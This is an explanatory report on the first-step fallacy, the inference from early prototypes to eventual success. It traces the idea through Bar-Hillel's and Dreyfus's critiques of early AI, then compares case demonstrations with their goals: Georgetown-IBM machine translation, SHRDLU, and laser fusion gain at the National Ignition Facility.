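# The first-step fallacy: what a working prototype shows about whether a technology will succeed

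## What the first-step fallacy is and where it comes from

The first-step fallacy is the inference from an early, limited success to the eventual success of a whole project. Someone builds a machine that does a small part of what they hope for and concludes that more work of the same kind will achieve the rest. The name comes from a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1960s and early 1970s. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of presenting modest programs as first steps towards machines with human intelligence. He credited the point to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and a pioneer of machine translation. People make the same inference outside computing whenever they offer a prototype, such as a drug that works in mice or a reactor that runs for a few seconds, as evidence about a finished technology.

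In this report, a *demonstration* is any working prototype, trial or test result that someone offers as evidence that a larger goal is within reach. The *goal* is the finished capability, stated with its scale, reliability, cost and conditions of use.

### The inference and its premises

Set out in steps, the inference runs:

1. The program does X.
2. X lies on a continuum that ends at the goal.
3. Nobody knows of an obstacle between X and the goal.
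4. Therefore continued work will reach the goal.

Dreyfus (1965) opened *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, with an example from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In a 1957 talk, Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that they would soon be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind had tackled. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; that one would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

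Simon had real but limited evidence. A group at Los Alamos had written a program that played poor but legal chess on a reduced board. Simon's own Logic Theorist, written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise that sets out to derive mathematics from logic. In 1958, before they had fully debugged their own chess program, the three men wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to get the problem-solving power they needed. By calling this extrapolation, they assumed premise 2, since extrapolating requires a line to extend.

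Premise 1 is the part an audience can check, and it is usually true, although the description of X can become exaggerated as people repeat it. Dreyfus traced this happening with the 1958 chess program, which its makers said was good in the opening. A year later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a symposium that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies up to some point in the middle game. At the same meeting, the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play a good game. In October 1960, the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

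Even if X is described honestly, the argument still depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 contains two claims. The first is that a single scale runs from X to the goal, so that one result can be nearer the goal than another. The second is that the kind of work that produced X can keep making progress along that scale. The first can be true and the second false, because the method may stop working before it reaches the goal.

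Premise 3 is about what people know, but the conclusion is about what will happen. The premise supports the conclusion only to the extent that someone has looked for obstacles in a way that would have found them. An optimist could close the gap by strengthening the premise to "there is no obstacle", but the premise would then already contain most of the conclusion. In a 2012 article, Dreyfus similarly objected that talk of a first step already includes the idea of a successful last step.

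### Bar-Hillel and the easy problems

Bar-Hillel knew the problem from his own work on mechanical translation. According to the Forbes article *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he organized the field's first international conference in 1952, after moving to MIT. The field's early success was the mechanical dictionary, a program that replaces each word or part of a word in a text, in turn, with an item from another language.

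In a 1960 survey of the field, which Dreyfus quotes at length, Bar-Hillel explained why this success had misled people. The first year of research brought a good deal of progress, and many researchers came to feel that a working system was close because they had solved so many problems quickly. But the problems solved were "many but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

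The fallacy arises from a selection effect. Researchers solve the easy problems first, so the share of problems solved overstates the share of the work done. Suppose a translation project has a hundred problems to solve and the team solves ninety in a year. If those were the easy ones, most of the work may remain, and the team could not tell this from the first year's record.

The following years bore Bar-Hillel out, at least for the methods of the day. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) put five government agencies' spending on machine translation at about $20 million over the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. He also quoted a 1966 report, distributed by the National Academy of Sciences, whose committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Useful machine translation did eventually arrive, by another route. Mitchell (2021), in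 *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists it among the advances of deep neural networks, which learn their behavior from large bodies of data. Bar-Hillel's diagnosis still holds, because it concerns what people could reasonably expect from the early results. His further argument that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible at all is a separate matter.

He raised the same objection against John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. "Programs with Common Sense" proposed a program that would reason from stored facts about what to do. In McCarthy's example, a person sitting at a desk wants to be at the airport. The program was to deduce from premises about the desk, the home, the car and the airport that the person should walk to the car.

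In the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper, Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He argued that a machine with human competence would have countless millions of facts in its memory, and that the decisive question was how it would pick out the few to use as premises for this deduction. McCarthy had put that question off to another paper. The example, he said, also left out most of what bears on the decision, such as whether a taxi would be cheaper, whether the traveler might cancel the flight, and the time of departure. To make the deduction sound, McCarthy would have to increase its complexity by "many orders of magnitude". Bar-Hillel thought the gap between the general program and its execution was so enormous that he needed more persuading that "even the first step in bridging this gap" had been taken.

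McCarthy agreed that the model would need to become more complex before it could deal with practical problems. But he thought the conceptual difficulties already arose at the present level of complexity, and that once researchers had solved them there, they could easily add complexity. This gives a reason for premise 2. If a toy problem already contains the hard part, solving it is excellent evidence that the full problem can be solved. But if the hard part is finding the relevant facts among millions, an argument of two dozen steps with hand-picked premises leaves it out. The two men disagreed about where the difficulty was, and neither the size of the example nor its success could settle that.

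Dreyfus quotes a later talk in which Bar-Hillel made the same point about the whole field, given to an AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Bar-Hillel said that people who get a computer to do something new tend to believe the remaining steps only require technical ability. They assume that a computer can do well whatever it can do at all. In his experience, the step from not doing something to doing it a little was "very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well.

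As Forbes tells it, Bar-Hillel planned to use chess to illustrate his argument at a cybernetics symposium in October 1967. His point was that a computer might play the first six or seven moves well, but you couldn't deduce from this that it would play the rest of the game well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt had reached the level of a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel gave his example anyway, and conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. Afterwards he went to MIT and played the program. It made its opening moves by the book, each within a second or so. At the tenth move he chose something no expert would recommend. The program ran for about a minute and a half, then blundered so badly that he could see he would win.

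That is one game, and the account of it is secondhand and gives no references. The same program, MacHack, beat Dreyfus, by his own account, and won a few tournament games before its results declined. In 1967, a program's good opening was poor evidence that it would play the middle game well. But this game was no evidence of a permanent limit, since a computer beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

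Bar-Hillel may have coined the phrase "first-step fallacy", but this is less certain than later writers suggest. Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that this was Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake, and Mitchell credits him with the term. According to Forbes, he wrote and talked about "the fallacy of the first step", but again there is no reference. The passages that Dreyfus quotes do not contain the phrase. In the talk to the computing association, Bar-Hillel speaks of people who "make a first step" and, a few sentences later, of "this fallacious thinking", but he does not join the two. The 1960 passage and the reply to McCarthy do not contain the phrase either, and no published text by Bar-Hillel has turned up that does. The argument is clearly his, but Dreyfus uses the label in his 1972 book, a page before he quotes the talk.

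### The tree and the alchemist

Dreyfus extended Bar-Hillel's account of translation to AI research as a whole. Nearly all the programs he examined belonged to symbolic AI, the early approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by written rules. As Dreyfus (1992) explains in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a computer's strings of bits can stand for anything, including features of the real world, and its programs can serve as rules for relating those features. A structure of symbols inside the machine can then match a state of affairs outside it, and the machine can draw conclusions about that state of affairs by operating on the symbols. For this to work, somebody has to state the relevant knowledge as facts and rules.

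In the 1965 paper Dreyfus claimed to find a recurrent pattern, "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He looked for it in four fields, of which translation was the clearest case. In game playing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had hardly improved in nine years. In problem solving, the General Problem Solver replaced the Logic Theorist and could handle the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and others like it, but by the end of 1962 Newell was admitting that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in elementary geometry, wrote in 1960 that almost no expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Three years later, machines were not doing so.

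The fourth field, pattern recognition, fits badly. Dreyfus himself says that it had difficulties but no simple early successes, though by 1972 he was asserting the pattern for all four fields. A larger problem is that a stall of five or ten years would look the same whether the methods had reached their limit or the work was merely hard. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary and had himself turned pessimistic about translation, made this point in a friendly preface to Dreyfus's book. He wrote that Dreyfus read slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, where another observer might see it as normal when overcoming enormous difficulties on the way to success.

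Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, maintained that the field was making tangible progress, and defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In the paper's best-known image, Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. With the moon overhead, a man ten meters up a tree really is ten meters closer to it. But the tree has a top, and nothing he learns about branches will help him past it. The distance a method has covered therefore doesn't show how far it can go.

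Dreyfus then asked which of two situations the researchers were in. They might be on a continuum like that of velocity, where progress gets harder as one approaches the speed of light, or they might face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. Dreyfus treats the discontinuity as the worse case, but the continuum can also defeat the optimist's argument. A body can gain speed forever without reaching the speed of light. Similarly, Premise 2 fails even on an unbroken scale if the goal is at or beyond a limit that the method can only approach. Dreyfus himself thought that the areas of intelligent activity are discontinuous and that the boundary was near.

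Feigenbaum and Feldman had also stated premise 3 in print, and unusually bluntly. They granted that existing programs stood at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, but saw no reason to suppose that researchers would never reach the human level. They wrote that no evidence, argument or proof had ever demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". Paul Armer, from whom they took the idea of the continuum, was more guarded. He allowed that machines might face an upper bound and said only that no evidence placed it close to the level machines had reached by then.

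Dreyfus replied by rewriting the passage as if a fifteenth-century alchemist had written it. He replaced the continuum of intelligence with a continuum of substances, and the human mind with the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn any element into any other. The alchemist can also say that his results so far are at a low level, that what matters is to keep working toward the goal, and, correctly, that nobody has proved the goal is unreachable. Alchemists had even distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and Dreyfus argued that this early success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years.

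The parody is an argument by counterexample. It applies the same form of reasoning to a different subject and reaches a conclusion everybody now rejects, which is enough to show that "no one has proved it impossible" cannot support "we shall get there". It gives no reason to think that AI research resembled alchemy in any other respect. Dreyfus relied on a separate argument for that, about how human beings process information. The parody also does not show that the goal itself was foolish. Dreyfus remarked that people did eventually get gold from lead, once they had abandoned the alchemical level for the chemical one and then for the nucleus. Similarly, he said that significant progress on the kinds of thinking he believed digital computers could not reproduce would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

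Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong and of classing as impossible some programs that a beginner could write. Another of his complaints bears directly on premise 3. He said Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. If Papert is right, Dreyfus made the same kind of mistake as Feigenbaum and Feldman, who were optimistic because they knew of no obstacle, since both sides treated the present limits of somebody's knowledge as a feature of the world.

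### From the 1972 book to 2012

By the time Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, new programs had appeared, and he made the same charge about them. Marvin Minsky of MIT had collected his students' projects in a 1968 volume and conceded that each had a narrow range of application. He argued that this did not indicate a lack of progress towards generality, because the programs were "steps toward ways to handle knowledge". Dreyfus called the remark "a new version of the first step fallacy". He pointed out that one of the programs, Ross Quillian's model of how people store the meanings of words, held definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated that it contained a few hundred facts and thought that great intelligence would need a million. He also admitted that the programs in his volume would bog down as their files grew.

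Revised editions followed in 1979 and 1992, and by the last of them Dreyfus regarded symbolic AI as a thing of the past. He describes how, in the late 1960s, researchers had one success after another in "micro-worlds", small artificial settings such as the simulated blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved in response to typed commands. It then looked as if researchers only had to extend the micro-worlds, combine them and make them more realistic. The work failed on children's stories, because nobody could give the programs the common sense of a four-year-old. Dreyfus wrote that this failure showed the research program had reached a dead end and that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed, although nobody had proved that AI of this sort was impossible. He welcomed the revival of neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, as a more plausible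 alternative.

Twenty years later, Dreyfus was less accommodating. The 2012 article covers AI from the symbolic programs of the 1960s to the "singularity", the moment when enthusiasts hope machines will outrun human intelligence and people will escape death by turning themselves into information. The works it cites include Feigenbaum's book on Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, Douglas Lenat's attempt to build a vast store of everyday knowledge, Rodney Brooks's robots, and Daniel Dennett on what it would take to make a conscious robot. It replaces the earlier image of climbing a tree with one of climbing a hill, which gives no assurance of reaching the sky. The 1965 paper had left open the possibility of a different kind of machine, but Dreyfus now saw no reason to think that AI was even possible. If it wasn't, he added, talk of incremental progress towards it would make no sense.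 This is weaker than saying that AI is impossible, but he was still withdrawing his earlier concession, and a reader who assumes he held the later view all along will misread the alchemy comparison.

Dreyfus also later credited the tree comparison to his brother Stuart, an engineer. Mitchell quotes a definition in which Dreyfus describes the fallacy as the claim that researchers have from the start been "inching along a continuum" that leads to AI, so that even a trivial improvement in a program counts as progress. He then cites Stuart's remark that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In 1965, Dreyfus had made the comparison in his own words, with a man instead of a monkey, and had thanked Stuart only as one of four people in the acknowledgments. Stuart may still have come up with the image first, in conversation.

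### Three readings of the charge

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus meant slightly different things by the fallacy, and Dreyfus's own meaning varied. To tell these meanings apart, it helps to compare the probability of reaching the goal (G) given the demonstration (D) with the probability of G before anyone had seen D.

*A first step is no guarantee.* On this reading, the probability of G given D is less than 1, and the mistake is to treat a forecast as settled. The example of the hill and the sky makes this point. It is a weak objection because it applies to almost every demonstration. It counts against Simon, who said flatly what computers would do within ten years, but hardly affects Feigenbaum and Feldman, who said in the passage Dreyfus parodied that there was no reason to suppose they would never arrive.

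*A first step is weak evidence.* Here D raises the probability of G, but by less than people suppose. Bar-Hillel takes this position in the 1960 survey and the later talk. He argues that the early problems were the easy ones, and that going from nothing to doing a thing badly is a shorter step than going from there to doing it well. His objection is about how far away the goal still is, and he does not deny that the early work leads toward it. An estimate of the remaining distance could in principle answer the objection.

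*A first step is no evidence at all.* The probability of G is the same after D as before. Dreyfus reaches this reading by correcting Bar-Hillel, whom he calls "too generous" for treating the fallacy as a mere overestimate of how easy progress will be. Dreyfus says that to claim even an easy first step, one must already have reason to believe that further steps of that kind could eventually reach the goal. He also suggests that Minsky's programs might be strides in the opposite direction, which would make D evidence against G.

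The third reading holds for the man in the tree. People can climb trees whether or not trees lead to the moon, so watching someone climb one is no evidence either way. Many demonstrations are different. Nobody knew beforehand whether the method could do X, and a method that could not do X could not reach the goal. Success rules out that way of failing and should raise the odds at least a little. The third reading is therefore a claim about a particular demonstration, and anyone who makes it has to show that X was to be expected even if the method could not reach the goal.

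## Comparing the demonstration with the goal

How much a demonstration proves depends on what its builders left out. An evaluator can identify these omissions by stating the goal precisely and then writing a *gap list* of every respect in which the demonstration falls short. Stating the goal first matters because people who start from the demonstration tend to word the goal so that the demonstration already half meets it. For example, "a machine that translates Russian" describes both a program that handles sixty prepared sentences and one that handles any Russian chemistry journal.

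A few questions will find most of the gaps:

- Who chose the inputs, and could an outsider have supplied others?
- How wide was the domain?
- Where did the builders draw the boundary of the system, and what did they leave outside it?
- How often did it work, counting the failures?
- At what scale did it run, and at what cost?
- How much did people help, before the run as well as during and after it?

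The question about inputs is often the quickest to settle. In 1961, at a conference in Teddington, England, a group under Ariadne Lukjanow showed a program that produced excellent translations from *Pravda*. The demonstrators refused every request to try it on other Russian texts, as Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

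Lukjanow had recently left Georgetown University, which had given the field's most famous demonstration seven years earlier. On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, more than sixty of them by IBM's count, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had gone to Bar-Hillel's 1952 conference as a skeptic and left wanting to run a small experiment with broad implications. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

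The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings. Each entry carried numerical codes, and under most of the rules the machine looked for a certain code on a neighboring entry and acted on what it found. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle. A code on the stem made the machine check the next entry, the ending. The ending *-a* carried the code 222, so the machine chose the second English equivalent, "angle".

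The dictionary held only the words that the chosen sentences needed. Garvin had also left out much of what makes Russian hard to translate. The sentences included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a program translating it into English has to determine where to put "the" and "a". Garvin used very few articles and tied those to particular words.

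One verb shows how closely the codes fitted the sentences. *Yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the machine chose between these two using a code on the word before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", because he appears for work late in the morning in the only sentence that pairs him with this verb. "Law" and "understanding" carried the code for "constitutes". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the verb's subject is "science", but Garvin put the code on "compounds" because it comes just before the verb. This produced the right translation without using the sentence's grammar, which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

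The demonstration wasn't a fraud. The program ran, and Garvin later claimed only that it could translate any sentence within its narrow specification if the dictionary held the words. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, which made up most of the set and followed a few patterns such as "X is produced from Y". With more dictionary entries, the program could have translated others of the same form. He rejects the claim for the dozen or so longer sentences on general subjects, which newspapers preferred to quote, because Garvin had designed their codes specifically for the demonstration.

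Reporters also confused the speed of one part of the system with the speed of the whole. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), said that the machine produced its translations at two and a half lines per second. This was the speed of the 701's printer, but the *Christian Science Monitor* reported it as the speed of translation. Further down, the release gave the computer's own rate as a sentence every six or seven seconds. Neither figure included the time the operator spent punching the cards, which several reporters recognized as a serious bottleneck.

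Dostert said nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. His forecasts were less cautious. He said electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact in five years, perhaps three. He thought scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as 100 rules and, according to Hutchins, told reporters that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported that he expected machines to read printed text in another three to five years. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), on the front page of the *New York Times*, reported that Cuthbert Hurd of IBM gave the same period for a purpose-built translating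 computer.

The press mostly saw one gap, the size of the vocabulary, and thought it would be easy to close. Plumb wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Kenny (1954) reported in the *Christian Science Monitor* that it could potentially hold hundreds of thousands. Both were describing memory capacity. But a larger dictionary also brings in words with more senses and sentences with more structures, and no one could tell from six rules written for sixty sentences how many more rules these would require. Very few reporters mentioned IBM's published warning that its programmers had needed two and a half times as many instructions for this small piece of two languages as for simulating the flight of a guided missile.

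The goal in those years was fully automatic, high-quality translation. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, Bar-Hillel (1959) took high quality to mean the work of an average qualified translator, and full automation to mean no correction by a human editor. He pointed out that a project could give up either half of the goal: an expert might be content with a rough version, or an agency might pay an editor. But he warned against output that reads smoothly and is right about 95 percent of the time. An editor who sees only fluent, grammatical English has few clues to where the errors are.

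| Question | Demonstration, 1954 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inputs? | The builders, who fitted the dictionary to them | Whoever has a text to translate |
| How wide was the domain? | 250 entries, simple statements, mostly chemistry | Scientific and technical writing in general |
| How did it settle ambiguity? | At most two English choices, picked by a code on a nearby entry | Every sense that a word has in use |
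| What was inside the boundary? | The steps from punched card to printout | The steps from foreign journal to readable English |
| How often did it work? | Every time, by IBM's account, on sentences tested beforehand by hand | As often as a qualified translator |
| How much did people help? | Garvin set the codes entry by entry for these sentences | Nobody prepares or edits the text |
| What did it cost? | The computer rented for $15,000 a month | No more than human translation |

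Dostert got the money he wanted from the Central Intelligence Agency, which paid Georgetown, through the National Science Foundation, about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later. Georgetown continued to work on machine translation, but after studying the 1954 codes for a few months, the enlarged team dropped the method that had impressed the press in New York.

A Soviet system of 1956 was also small, with 952 English words. But its builders recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, and kept the rules of grammar separate from the dictionary. Hutchins judges that this made the system easy to extend to other subjects. Two demonstrations can therefore look alike in size and polish even if people can build on only one of them, so a list of the gaps between a demonstration and the goal should cover how the system works as well as what it did.

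By the mid-1960s, the American agencies funding this research were disappointed enough to appoint the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to review it. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text into useful text, with no human translating or editing. The committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific writing by machine in this sense. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to edit it. The edited version took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

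The committee also had figures for quality and price. In a test with physics texts, people who read unedited machine translations scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people who read human translations, and took 21 percent longer. People who read edited machine translations scored 13 percent lower and took 11 percent longer. The Air Force's machine-aided service cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged about $33. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

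ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The committee invited readers to compare these translations with sentences from 1954, which were easier to read despite being ten years older. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

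Hutchins complains that ALPAC used the 1954 output as a yardstick without recognizing how artificial it was. The complaint is only partly fair, because ALPAC described the early text as "simple, or selected" and said that excellent results on such text had no practical and little theoretical significance. But the later Georgetown system did not grow out of the 1954 program, so the comparison shows how much easier the task was when the builders chose the sentences, not that a method got worse. Dreyfus quoted ALPAC's bleak verdict, but the committee also admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success.

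### SHRDLU and the closed world of blocks

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, did much better on inputs. Users could type ordinary English sentences that Winograd had not prepared, as long as they kept to the program's vocabulary and subject. If a user asked for a red block that had something on top of it, the program cleared the top first. It also worked out what the word "it" referred to, and could explain why it had made an earlier move. Most of the gaps between the demonstration and the goal concern the domain, which was a simulated table of toy blocks.

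The domain was a simulated table with a box and some colored blocks and pyramids, which a simulated arm could move. The program had a complete record of these objects and their positions, and relied on that completeness. In Winograd's published dialogue, the user says that the blue pyramid is his, and that he owns the blocks that are not red but nothing that supports a pyramid. He then asks whether he owns the box, and the program answers no, although nobody had told it anything about who owned the box. A search that finds nothing shows that a statement is false in a closed world, where the record contains every truth, but in an open world it usually means only that nobody has entered the fact.

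The closed world also helped with language. The word "it" is much easier to interpret when the table holds only a dozen objects and people can do only a few things with them. Nobody in the world of blocks had a reason to joke, complain or hint about a block, so the program didn't have to distinguish those kinds of remarks.

In his introduction to the 1979 edition of his book, Dreyfus denied that researchers could combine such micro-worlds into the everyday world. By "world" he meant an organized whole of objects, purposes, skills and practices, within which things have their meaning. He argued that a set of related facts about blocks is not a small world in this sense. A child's world includes blocks, but also parents, games, quarrels and bedtime.

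Ownership illustrates Dreyfus's point. SHRDLU treated a thing as owned if it was labeled as owned. A person who owns a block can lend it, sell it, or object when somebody takes it. To give the program that concept, a programmer would have to add trade, promises, theft and much else. A separate micro-world of ownership would not help, since each of those ideas depends on others outside it. Physicists can study an isolated system and later treat it as part of a larger one, but Dreyfus thought the domains of human life are not related in this way. People make sense of business or play by drawing on an everyday understanding they already have, so a programmer can't assemble that understanding from models of business and play.

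This is a stronger claim than a gap list can support. The list would include an entry such as "has no concept of ownership" without showing whether somebody could add one. Dreyfus held that such additions would never form a coherent whole. The failure of the work on children's stories is consistent with his view, but, like the earlier stalls, it is also consistent with the task being very hard but possible.

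The argument also depends on the goal. SHRDLU is a long way from holding a conversation with a four-year-old, but it has far fewer gaps if the goal is to direct a crane in an automated warehouse by typed commands, because a world with a complete inventory and a few permitted actions is close to the real conditions there.

### The energy accounts of laser fusion

The effect of moving the boundary can be calculated for laser fusion. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams to create X-rays that implode a tiny fuel capsule until atomic nuclei in it fuse. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) reports that a shot in December 2022 used 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light and released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. The gain, or energy out divided by energy in, was 1.54.

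"Energy in" here means the light that reached the target. The facility drew about 300 MJ of electricity from the grid to fire the laser, according to a speaker at the press conference, who added that the designers had built the laser for maximum energy rather than efficiency (Rev transcript, 2022). The shot returned about 1 percent of the energy drawn from the grid. The gain is higher if the input includes only the energy that ended up in the fuel capsule. In Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long awaited fusion milestone*, Michael Campbell, who led NIF's construction until 1999, puts that input at only around 0.25 MJ and the gain at around 10.

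The best shot since then, still the record in April 2026, came on April 7, 2025. It produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The facility's director gives slightly different figures of 2.05 MJ and 4.2. The table compares the two shots, assuming that the 2025 shot also drew about 300 MJ from the grid and, in the last row, that a power station would turn 40 percent of the fusion energy into electricity.

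| Boundary | Energy in | Gain, December 2022 | Gain, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the fuel capsule | about 0.25 MJ in 2022 | around 10 | not calculated |
| Laser light on the target | 2.05 MJ, then 2.08 MJ | 1.54 | 4.13 |
| Electricity from the grid | about 300 MJ | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Electricity in, electricity out | about 300 MJ | 0.004 | 0.011 |

All of these figures are correct. A physicist needs the gain on laser light to judge the target, and the last row is the one that matters for a power station. Companies in the field also use the wider boundary. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper about a machine planned by the company Pacific Fusion, puts NIF's facility gain at 0.016, which is roughly the 5 MJ from NIF's February 2024 shot divided by 300 MJ. The paper gives 1.36 and 4.75 for two target designs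 on the company's own machine, but these are predictions from a party with an interest in the result.

A laser fusion power plant must generate at least enough electricity to run its own laser. Let *e* be the fraction of the laser's electricity that becomes light, *G* the gain, or fusion energy released per unit of light energy, and *c* the fraction of fusion energy that the plant turns into electricity. Each unit of electricity fed to the laser then produces *e* × *G* × *c* units, so the plant breaks even when that product is 1. NIF's laser has an *e* of about 0.007, so with *c* at 0.4 it would need a gain of about 370 to break even. A laser with an efficiency of 10 percent would need a gain of 25, and at a gain of 100 it would use a quarter of the plant's output. This is consistent with *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024), which gives a target gain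 of 30 to 100 as the requirement for fusion energy. The paper also argues that NIF's configuration and limited laser energy will make such gains hard to reach.

A similar calculation gives the shot rate and the price a plant could pay for targets. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity at 40 percent conversion needs 2,500 MJ of heat every second. If each target releases 250 MJ, the plant needs ten shots a second, or 864,000 targets a day. Each shot yields 100 MJ of electricity. If a quarter goes back to the laser, the remaining 75 MJ, or about 21 kilowatt-hours, would sell for about a dollar at five cents per kilowatt-hour. That dollar has to pay for the target and everything else, including the building, the laser and the staff, so the target can cost only a fraction of it. On the same assumptions, the electricity from NIF's record shot would be worth about five cents, before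 paying for the power the laser used.

The laser in the 2024 paper would deliver 10 MJ of light per shot and fire every 30 minutes, a large advance on NIF. At a gain of 30, each shot would release 300 MJ. Averaged over the half hour, that is about 170 kilowatts of heat, or 1/15,000 of what the imagined plant needs.

NIF's yields have also varied between shots of the same target design. The shot of April 2025 repeated a design that had given 5 MJ, for a gain of 2.4, earlier that year. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. Small differences in target manufacture and laser delivery can therefore change the yield by more than half, and a plant would have to control them at ten shots a second.

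The comparison should also include wear, because a power plant would put 36,000 shots an hour through its optics. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, told users in February that debris was damaging the facility's final optics in a way not seen before, and that the facility had temporarily cut its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ. He said his staff understood the mechanisms, had demonstrated solutions, and were refurbishing the 32 worst beamlines.

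The demonstration did remove one important doubt about laser fusion power, which would have been finished if ignition had proved impossible at this scale. In ignition, the fusion reactions themselves supply the heat that keeps the fuel burning. Nobody had achieved this in a laboratory before NIF did it in August 2021, and NIF has done it several times since. The people who announced the 2022 result did not claim much more. AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* reports that the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, called laser fusion energy achievable but "very distant".

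NIF's main purpose is to serve the US nuclear weapons program, not to generate power. Brunton reports that his staff have used an ignition shot to help certify a warhead, the W87-1. NIF works for that purpose, though it has a maintenance problem. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile* (2026) announced approval of an upgrade, also for the weapons stockpile. Brunton expects the upgraded facility to deliver 2.6 MJ of laser light and more than 30 MJ of fusion energy, starting in 2032 if the funding holds. Thirty MJ would be a gain of about 12, which would be very useful for weapons research but still well below what a power plant needs.

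### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have a standard scale for this kind of comparison, called technology readiness levels. NASA began to develop it in the 1970s, and the version now in general use has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 2 someone has formulated an application. Level 3 is an experimental proof of concept. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they work in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the important stresses of real use. Level 6 requires a prototype of the system in such an environment, and level 7 requires a prototype in the actual operating environment. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in service.

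To use the scale, people have to say where a test took place and how much of the system the test included. Both questions are on the gap list, and the press in 1954 asked neither. The Georgetown program was at most a proof of concept for translating Russian journals, and Hutchins insists that it was not even a prototype. A technology's level also depends on its intended use. NIF's laser is in service as a research instrument, but it would be near the bottom of the scale as a laser for a power plant.

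The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has pressed the Pentagon to use these levels. In a 1999 report on weapons programs, it found that technologies that were mature when a program adopted them generally went into products without much trouble, while immature ones contributed to delays and rising costs. GAO recommended that a technology reach level 7 before a weapons program depends on it. Its later annual reviews found that major weapons programs that began development with immature technologies had larger cost increases, on average, than those that began with mature ones.

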